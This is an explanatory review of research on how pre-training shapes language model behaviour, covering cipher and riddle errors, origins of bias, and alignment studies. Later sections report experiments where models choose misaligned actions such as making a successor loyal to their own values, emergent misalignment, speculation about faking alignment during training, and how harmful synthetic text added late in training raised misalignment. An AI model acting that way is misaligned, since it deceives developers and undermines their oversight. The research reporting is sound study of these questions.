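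The largest models were generally the least truthful, the reverse of the result for colours. A small model that has barely learned a topic may produce something unrelated, while a larger one matches the frequencies in the text more closely and so repeats a widespread myth, as with the wrong date in the bridge example. For typical colours, a larger model can draw on better evidence from other contexts, but a question about a myth resembles the passages that contain it.

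Lin and colleagues expected this result if models learn false answers from their training text, and suggested training on objectives other than imitation. Post-training now does this to some extent and reduces common misconceptions, so the 2021 scores are a poor guide to current assistants. A high score on the same questions would also be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for five years and may be in the training data.

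### One right answer, two levels of accuracy

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Web forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. The procedure is the same for every message, so decoding accuracy shouldn't depend on how likely people are to write the message.

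McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that the probability of a text would affect how accurately language models process it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 0 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplication and reversing the order of words. For the cipher tests, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less probable versions of each. For example, they changed "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" to "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then scrambled the order of the words. Each replacement word had as many letters and tokens as the original, so the less probable sentences were the same length as the originals.

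GPT-4's accuracy varied with the probability of the answer, the input and the task itself:

| Task | What varied | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode in rot-13 | input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

Many of the errors were fluent English. One message, encoded with a rare shift of 12, said that something was not exactly planned from the beginning. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

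The split of words into tokens, which is part of the difficulty with counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, seems unlikely to explain the errors here. When McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 single-token words, they got more than 99% right. The researchers claim that improbable answers are harder for a model than probable ones, not that models are unable to decode ciphers, and they note that better prompts can raise accuracy a lot.

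They explain the effect with Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect looking for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate fits the coded message, and the second how probable it is as text. With a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong candidate, and the second makes no difference. A neural network's estimate is rarely exactly zero. Suppose it gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 under the correct sentence and 0.001 under a wrong but more natural one. If the wrong sentence is 10,000 times as probable in ordinary text, the scores are 0.9 and 10, and the model answers wrongly. If better training cuts 0.001 to 0.00001, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the correct sentence wins. (The rule describes the problem the model has to solve. Nobody assumes that the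 network carries out this calculation.)

On this account, better decoding skill reduces the influence of text frequency without removing it. A sufficiently improbable message would still cause an error.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before its answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave an early version some of the same tasks. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. The lower figure is far above GPT-4's 13%, but the 45-point gap is about as large as GPT-4's.

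The frequency of the task mattered less. In the first tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task, such as alphabetical and reverse alphabetical sorting. But many of its scores were close to 100%, so the tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When McCoy and colleagues used only words that began with the same letter, o1 was clearly better at ordinary alphabetical order. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on those with a shift of 12 when the messages were less probable.

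The reasoning o1 produced was also longer for the rarer version of a task. When forming acronyms, o1 used far more tokens to take the second letter of each word than the first, though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% against 100%). McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model writes its reasoning by predicting probable text, and it may also favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. They propose using ordinary program code for such tasks, because it doesn't make probabilistic judgments.

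Later cipher tests on reasoning models are narrower. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes single queries to DeepSeek-R1. The model decoded a message correctly, but its long chain of reasoning repeatedly included the objection that the result "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a text with a shift of 3, it produced correct intermediate steps and a wrong final answer. One query of each type can't establish an error rate, but the second of those two causes would produce this kind of repeated objection.

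*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that generates instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. The instructions improved accuracy most on uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at low reasoning effort. Models therefore seem to do worse on rare shifts partly because they lack a skill that a clear explanation can provide.

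### Rare programming languages

Programming offers a similar comparison, because a programmer can solve the same problem in a popular language or an obscure one. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and tested five models on them in five esoteric languages, which were designed as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even though the prompts included the documentation. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

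Python has 340 times as many public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub as Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. But rarity can't fully explain the gap in performance, because these languages are also hard to use by design. Models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028, so the number of repositories doesn't predict which language is hardest for them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found a similar gap across eight languages. On hard problems, top models succeeded 50–63% of the time in popular languages and 0–6% in less popular ones. Most of the failed programs in popular languages ran but gave wrong answers or crashed, while most of those in less popular languages didn't compile.

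A few months later, coding agents had closed most of the gap on the esoteric languages. An agent is a model that can run programs, read the results and revise its work over many steps. The table compares GPT-5.4's best result in Sharma and Chopra's tests with its score as an agent, as listed on the web page *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*:

| Language | GitHub repositories | Best result without an agent | As an agent |
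|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The accompanying paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), explains how. The strongest agents mostly wrote a program in a familiar language that generated the obscure code, then tested the output and corrected the generator. When agents were forbidden to do this, they did worse in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Weaker agents gained much less from their tools, and Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3% across the four languages. Written advice did little for the weaker agents, while working helper code improved the middling agents but not the weakest.

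Rarity no longer prevents the best agents from answering correctly in these languages. It still affects how they reach an answer, since they do much of the work in languages that are common in the training text.

### Missing knowledge or bias?

For rare facts, these errors are well described as a lack of knowledge rather than a bias, because a retrieved document often corrects them. But a lack of knowledge can itself produce systematic errors, which lean one way. Suppose that a model has learned only the nationality of an obscure Peruvian painter, and that 30% of the Peruvian painters in its training text were born in Lima. Lima may well be its best guess for the birthplace of this painter and of every other Peruvian painter it has no record of. At low temperature, it will give that answer each time and be wrong in about 70% of cases, always in favour of the capital.

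One way to separate the two is to ask a question with nothing to know. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no hidden message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. They modelled the scores a model gave to the possible answers as

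scores = prior + evidence from the prompt + noise,

with all three terms on a logarithmic scale. Random strings supply no evidence for any shift, which leaves the prior and the noise, and averaging over many strings removes most of the noise. All three models they tested clearly favoured some shifts, and each had its own pattern. Missing knowledge can't explain this. The frequency of shifts on the web probably isn't the only cause either, since that should have pushed all three models in similar directions.

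Another test is to give models the relevant knowledge and see whether they still make the error. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave models formal rules for a C-like language and had them predict whether a program would run or which rule it would break. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers swapped or obscured the language's keywords, even though the prompt still gave the rules. They conclude that models rely on patterns from pre-training instead of applying the rules systematically. Accuracy was also lower on machine-generated programs with ordinary keywords, so some of the errors may reflect general difficulty.

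The clearest evidence of bias comes from riddles. In one old riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the puzzle disappears and simple counting gives the answer. They made 30 such pairs and put each question ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave six questions each to 100 people:

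| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models used a trick that the question didn't need. To find out whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more strongly a riddle was memorised, the higher the odds of solving it (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the lower the odds of solving its altered version (0.76). If the models had only lacked knowledge, greater familiarity with the original shouldn't have made the altered version harder.

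*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same pattern in eleven models, using 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions, where they often repeated the standard solution. Performance reliably improved when prompts asked for structured thinking, but the gap didn't close.

Training for reasoning might reduce the bias further, but the riddle experiment can't show by how much, because all nine models answered without their extended reasoning modes. Even without these modes, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped using the trick when the riddle no longer needed one, while every other model kept using it in more than a third of its answers to altered riddles. All the researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), including critics of AI reasoning, accepted that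 failures found in some models, especially small open ones, may not occur in the newest.

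## Do a model's leanings come from pre-training or from later training?

A model that recites an old riddle word for word almost certainly learned it in pre-training, but for most leanings there is no such evidence of where they came from. If an assistant tends to give socially liberal answers, the cause could be the web pages it learned from, the sample conversations in its instruction data or the tastes of the people who rated its replies. A released assistant has been through all of these stages, so a test of its answers measures only their combined effect.

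In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave a political questionnaire to 14 models. Google's BERT and its variants scored as more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models. This may be because early models learned more from books, which tend to be less liberal than modern web text, or because OpenAI trained its later GPT models on human feedback. The result fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the difference came from pre-training or later training.

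### Before and after post-training

One test is to question the same model before and after post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, report such a comparison for belief bias, in which prior beliefs distort judgments about whether an argument is logically valid. They score each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 for no systematic bias. On one version of the test, Google's T5 scored −0.03 as a base model and 0.50 after instruction tuning. The instruction data seems to be the cause, and Itzhak and others had pointed to instruction tuning for this reason in earlier work.

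A base model may have a tendency that doesn't show until it learns to answer questions properly. Itzhak and colleagues call the hidden tendency latent bias and the measurable one observed bias. Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning can't show whether the tuning created a bias or exposed one. To find out, researchers have to change either pre-training or instruction tuning and keep the other fixed.

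### More pre-training on partisan text

Feng and colleagues continued pre-training separate copies of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) on each of six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They first removed potentially hateful content to avoid creating hateful models.

They measured the shift with the political compass test, which turns responses to 62 statements into two scores between −10 and 10, one for social views (liberal to conservative) and one for economic views (left to right). RoBERTa predicts missing words, so the researchers had it fill in a sentence about whether "I" agree with each statement and compared the probabilities of words like "support" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote free replies, which another model classified as agreement or disagreement.

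Left-leaning corpora generally moved the models left and right-leaning ones moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit text took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. News had more effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 on average, against 0.61 for Reddit. Using more text and more passes through it didn't push the models towards the extremes. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects of the original pre-training are hard to overturn, though they add that their corpora may have been too small or the training too short.

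Some of the effect survived further training. The researchers trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. The left-leaning news version detected hate speech against Black people with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the right-leaning Reddit version. For hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored 86.2% and the right-leaning version 86.9%. Left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with misinformation from left-leaning ones, and right-leaning versions did the opposite.

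These differences are small, and they don't all fit the pattern. The right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men, although the pattern predicts that right-leaning versions do better on dominant groups. The questionnaire is also crude, with vague statements and a focus on Western debates. Still, the experiment showed that political text can change a model's answers and that later training on identical data doesn't necessarily erase the change. Because the partisan text was always added at the end of pre-training, the experiment can't show how much a partisan website contributes when it is mixed into the corpus from the beginning.

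### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether biases come from pre-training or instruction data, using two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The instruction dataset associated with OLMo is Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each base model on both datasets, which they called cross-tuning. Models tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if instruction data causes them, while models with the same base should have similar biases if pre-training does.

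The experiment used three random seeds for each combination, which makes twelve models. A seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Without the repeats, a difference between two models could be due to chance.

The tests covered 32 cognitive biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each. Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that contains a trigger. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what share of a resource the model would allocate to some purpose. The other prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is positive if mentioning 74% raises the average answer.

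OLMo and T5 suited the experiment because they leaned in opposite directions on some biases. On belief bias with valid arguments, OLMo scored −0.32 after its usual instruction tuning and T5 scored 0.50. After the instruction data were swapped, most OLMo models remained negative and most T5 models remained positive, so the direction followed the base model rather than the instruction data.

To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between points. For each model, let a be its average distance to models in its own group and b its average distance to models in the other group. The silhouette score is the average of

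s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when the grouping is uninformative. Here are the results:

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model matters more than the instruction data, but neither accounts for much of the variation. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and the figure for instruction data was about 4%. Randomness in training is probably one reason these effects are small, since some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Even scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the original models tuned on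 the same data (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Instruction data also had a statistically significant effect on scores for individual scenarios, with a silhouette score of 0.034, compared with 0.066 for the base model.

In this design, "pre-training" includes everything about the base model. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the researchers can't attribute the biases to the text alone. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and freezing the weights might itself preserve the base model's tendencies. To check, they tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The biases of these models also grouped by base model, which makes LoRA an unlikely explanation. Because the two base models are about the same size,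 the result also reduces the worry about size.

The swap involved only instruction tuning. Preference training could have a stronger effect, as it did in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison, where it worsened a model's calibration but instruction tuning did not.

### Changing what the text says about AI

The most direct method is to pre-train several models from scratch and change only the text of interest, but this is rare because it is expensive. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues made an early attempt to build human preferences into pre-training, a step developers usually leave to post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cite that work as a precursor in *Alignment Pretraining*, but ask a more specific question about the many stories and warnings on the web in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. They ask whether training on this text makes a model more inclined to choose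 such behaviour when told that it is an AI.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. There were four main versions:

- an unfiltered one, trained on ordinary text
- a filtered one, from which a blocklist removed most text about AI (9.3% of the pre-training data)
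- one with ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly
- one with ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave well

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens and included news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. Many of the favourable ones described an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which they regarded as misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and these questions also served as the basis for the synthetic documents. Another 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.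 Each percentage below is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats that included both orders of the options. The last column gives results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
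| mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| bad AIs added in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| bad AIs added at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| good AIs added in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| good AIs added at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

A model that chose at random or always picked the first option would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model's 44.7% is weak evidence that ordinary web text made it prefer misaligned actions. The models trained on text about bad AIs late in training do show such a preference, since they chose the misaligned action well over half the time. Text that portrayed AIs favourably had an even larger effect in the other direction, and it reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did.

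### How much survived post-training

All versions went through the same post-training. The researchers first tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations, going through the set twice, and then applied preference training on 270,000 pairs of responses. About 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs were safety examples.

The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with favourable text throughout was 35.5 percentage points before post-training and 24.2 points afterwards. Roughly two-thirds of the gap therefore remained, though the prompts differed somewhat between the two tests. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two post-trained models scored 34.9% and 13.2%. Unfavourable text added at the very end had a smaller lasting effect, with that model's lead over the unfiltered model shrinking from 28.8 points to 9.1 after post-training.

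The model that had been trained throughout on data that included documents about bad AIs chose the misaligned action 20.9% of the time after post-training, much less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training target it, and they cite other work with that result. But this model's misalignment had already dropped early in midtraining, while the share of documents about bad AIs stayed the same. They have no clear explanation for that drop.

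Chance is one possible explanation, because Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, whereas Itzhak and colleagues trained every combination with three seeds. The error bars in the Tice study reflect changes in the wording and order of the question, not differences between training runs. The result for favourable text is more secure because it doesn't depend on a single run. Tice and colleagues added such text at three different times, to both filtered and unfiltered corpora, and all six post-trained models scored between 7% and 14%.

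### Objections to planting favourable text

The synthetic documents were based on the test questions, with about 2,800 favourable documents per question, so the models might simply have learned the answers. The best evidence against this is that the misalignment rate fell from 39.6% to 5.9% on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. This evidence is limited, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover familiar worries of AI safety researchers.

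In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories were much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The targeted documents lowered the models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but otherwise changed their general personality very little. They seem to have taught the models how an AI behaves in a certain type of dilemma, not a broadly better character.

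Someone could also object that choosing a virtuous option in a quiz is not the same as behaving well. The researchers agree that they measured inclinations, not actions, and say that models of this size can't carry out the long tasks a realistic test would need.

Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking by the AI itself might have made the planted text unnecessary. The test questions concerned those behaviours, but the safety examples in the post-training data mainly concerned dangerous or toxic requests from users. OLMo-2 7B, a public model that never had the planted documents, chose the misaligned action only 7.7% of the time under the same instruction, slightly less than the 9.3% for the model with favourable text throughout. The comparison isn't controlled, because OLMo-2's training differed in many ways, but it shows that a model can reach a low score without the planted text.

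Tice and colleagues reply that the two methods can work together, and that starting early may have a benefit their tests don't measure. If a model acquires a bad goal early in post-training and realises that it is being trained, it might fake good behaviour to protect the goal. Starting post-training with better inclinations could make this less likely, though that is so far a conjecture.

Models trained with planted text also scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven standard benchmarks, and the model with favourable text throughout fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. It would take repeated runs to know how much of this is chance. The planted text did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly.

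Finally, someone could use the same method to plant bad examples instead of good ones. The researchers respond that post-training is open to the same abuse, and that the harmful effect is modest compared with the benefit. This holds when the text is spread through the whole corpus, but harmful text added at the very end raised the base model's misalignment rate by almost 29 points, with only another billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic.

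### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, which would explain why a small amount of later training fails to override pre-training. Elasticity combines resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the further a model has been trained away from that distribution, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction.

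The theory treats a language model as a compression program. A token to which the model gives the probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a lower loss also compresses its text better. Take a large dataset D₁ for pre-training and a small one D₂ for alignment, and add a very small third dataset that disturbs the model. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

(worsening on D₂) / (worsening on D₁) is of the order of |D₁| / |D₂|,

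where the bars denote the amount of data. With 550 billion tokens of pre-training and midtraining and about 4 billion of instruction tuning, as in the experiment with stories about AI, the ratio is about 140. A small disturbance would damage the model's fit to the instruction data roughly 140 times as much as its fit to the pre-training text, up to a constant that the theorem leaves open. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the softer one stretches more.

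The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats all the datasets as one pool, so it doesn't account for their order. But order clearly mattered for the synthetic documents. Half a billion tokens about good AIs at the very end lowered the base model's misalignment rate to 0.9%, while eleven times as many tokens spread through the corpus lowered it only to 9.2%.

To demonstrate resistance, Ji and colleagues saved successive versions of a model during instruction tuning and collected answers from each. They trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when the later version was trained on the earlier one's answers, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on one dataset. Ji and colleagues conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than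 it moves to a later one. But some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the two kinds of training used different text. Loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They also ran a version with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline is expected, since unsafe examples teach unsafe answers, but the lower final scores are surprising. The initial fall was also steeper for larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and for versions of one small model with more pre-training, across a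 range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

### Persona selection

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, proposes that a model learns many characters in pre-training. To predict novels, interviews and forum posts, it has to learn how different kinds of people speak and act. It also learns how AIs behave, in fiction and in reality. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine the system's behaviour.

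On this view, every training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. The reasoning has the form of Bayes' rule:

odds after training = odds before training × ratio of likelihoods.

Suppose the pre-training text makes a scheming AI and a well-meaning one equally likely. An example in which the assistant patiently fixes a user's code is about as likely from either character, so the odds stay even. Openly admitting a costly mistake might be five times as likely from the well-meaning one, which would make the odds five to one in its favour. (The numbers are invented, and nobody claims that the network does this sum.)

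This could explain why so much of the planted text's effect survived. A scheming AI might also refuse to help a user build a weapon, so even thousands of examples of such refusals are weak evidence about whether the Assistant would deceive its developers. The pre-training text remains the main evidence on that question.

Several experiments with other models fit this picture. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm humans, which is the best-known case of emergent misalignment. The broader effect disappears if the prompts ask for insecure code, because an obliging programmer would also write it on request. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin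 doing so. As with the synthetic articles about AIs, describing a character was enough to change how the model behaved.

Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, so fine-tuning seems to have used a character the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues warn that such findings may be biased toward pre-training, because patterns left over from it could be easier to interpret, and so easier to find, than new ones.

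Some behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No" and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, and suggest that the model was trying to portray an Assistant with contradictory traits. They put other odd mistakes, such as wrong answers to altered riddles, down to limited ability. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, since almost any unhumanlike error could count as a poor performance of a humanlike character.

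Marks and colleagues recommend adding good AI role models to the training data, and report that Anthropic has already done this in a separate midtraining phase. They cite Tice and colleagues as evidence that text about bad AIs makes the finished assistant worse and text about good ones makes it better. But text about bad AIs made the assistant worse only when it came late. When it was present throughout, the finished assistant was better than the unfiltered one, which persona selection wouldn't predict. Marks and colleagues also propose using fictional stories to provide some of the role models, but stories worked poorly in the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

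The two theories differ on how much a small set of documents can influence a model. If elasticity is the main cause, the amount of text matters most, and a small set would have little lasting influence. According to persona selection, a small set can matter a great deal if it concerns the right character. The success of late, targeted documents favours persona selection, while the experiments with unsafe answers fit elasticity better. The theories are compatible, and both may be partly right.

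### From small models to large ones

The controlled experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The ones trained on stories about AI often match Llama 2, a model from 2023, on standard benchmarks, and their makers say they are well behind the frontier. None of the experiments tested reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers or training aimed at reasoning, both now common at the leading companies. A model trained on rewards doesn't have to match the frequencies in any text, so it may move further from its pre-training than a model that only imitates examples.

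The steeper rebound in larger models suggests instead that pre-training's influence grows with scale. But the trend covers only three model sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues leave open what happens at larger sizes. The evidence from GPT-4o shows that a much larger model still uses concepts from pre-training after post-training, but not what share of the model's leanings those concepts account for.

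Outsiders can't tell which stage of training most commercial models' leanings come from, because these experiments require the base model's weights or control over its training data. This also makes it hard to explain why different models develop similar utilities, since companies use much of the same web text and similar post-training methods.

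## Can a next-token predictor have preferences about the world?

A base model has learned only to predict the next token, but when someone asks it to choose between two outcomes, it may already lean towards one of them. It is tempting to describe such leanings with a utility function. The trouble is that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. Let π(h) be whatever a system does in the situation h, and define

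U(h, a) = 1 if the action a is π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Any system maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. A rock, for example, maximises the one that gives 1 to lying still. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs discussed this triviality problem in 2014. A utility function is informative only if it rules something out in cases that weren't used to construct it. "This program prefers to win at chess" is informative because it predicts moves in positions nobody has seen. A ranking of 500 outcomes that fits a model's forced choices is also informative, because 500 numbers could easily fail to account for the choices between all 124,750 pairs.

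By the same standard, a claim about a predictor's preferences has to predict the model's output better than the simpler description that the model continues a text the way its training corpus would.

### The simulator and its characters

Given the opening of a crime novel, a base model can write the thief's plan for a robbery and then the detective's plan to stop it. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that asking which plan the model wants to succeed confuses the network with the characters it writes. In janus's terms, the network is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, while the thief and the detective are simulacra, characters that exist only in the text the rule produces. Similarly, a failed exam is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen.

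On this account, goals belong to the characters the network writes. The network will just as readily continue a story about someone with the opposite goals, or drop a character when the scene ends. Much of what it predicts, such as the year in a timestamp, isn't the action of anyone with a goal. A better predictor also doesn't write only cleverer characters, because it has to predict foolish ones accurately too.

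Someone could still claim that one constant character stands behind the others and wants only to predict well. In new situations, such a character would try to make its text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. In an example from *janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a person who had to predict the text of a manuscript might phone a librarian at Oxford and ask what the text is. GPT could probably explain how to make the call, but it just predicts the text. According to the post, this should remain true however good the predictions become.

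### Broad, dense and shallow

In 2023, another pseudonymous writer, porby, tried to explain why predictors behave this way. In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he accepts that a utility function can describe a predictor and asks what shape that function would have.

porby's argument starts with how often training gives a score. In pre-training, every prediction is immediately scored against the token that actually came next. He calls this scoring dense, because each output has its own score, and broad, because the scores cover trillions of tokens on every subject. In a later *FAQ*, he illustrates sparse scoring with a simulated two-legged figure that earns 100 points only if it reaches a distant line. If it gets there at all, it might flop along like a fish or exploit a software bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. If every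 movement also earns points for resembling human motion and saving energy, the figure is much more likely to walk. Each extra constraint excludes some of the strange goals and strategies that would otherwise have earned a full score.

Sparse scores also encourage intermediate steps. An agent that earns points only at the end of a long game has to learn thousands of moves that earn no points themselves. porby calls the tendency to take such steps towards a goal "instrumentality".

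A next-token predictor gains little from steering toward more predictable text. In a context where "all" comes next 70% of the time and "the" 30%, the best possible average loss is 0.61. If the model raises the probability of "all" to 0.9 because "all" tends to lead to more predictable text, the average loss on this token rises to 0.76. Later tokens don't make up for the increase, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Training therefore removes the bias toward "all". porby accepts that a model might learn a preference for good predictions if reinforcement learning rewarded it for the number of correct ones over a whole episode.

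The remaining utility function is shallow. One way to write it, for a context x, is

U(q | x) = Σ p(w | x) ln q(w),

where q(w) is the probability the model gives to the token w, p(w | x) is how often w follows x in the text, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the average loss with its sign reversed, and it is highest when q equals p. The model reaches the maximum simply by producing the right probabilities. A world in which "all" always came next would allow a loss of zero instead of 0.61, but the function contains no term for bringing that world about, because it takes the context and its frequencies as given.

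It also leaves the model with no inconsistency to resolve. A person who wanted poverty to fall on Mondays and rise on Tuesdays would have conflicting goals, but a predictor can continue a charity's appeal and a tyrant's speech in opposite directions without conflict, because each continuation is right for its context. So porby sees no pressure on an ideal predictor to become more coherent by settling on one goal.

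### Goal agnosticism

porby calls this property goal agnosticism. A system has it if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences over external world states, meaning preferences about the world that hold whatever the prompt is.

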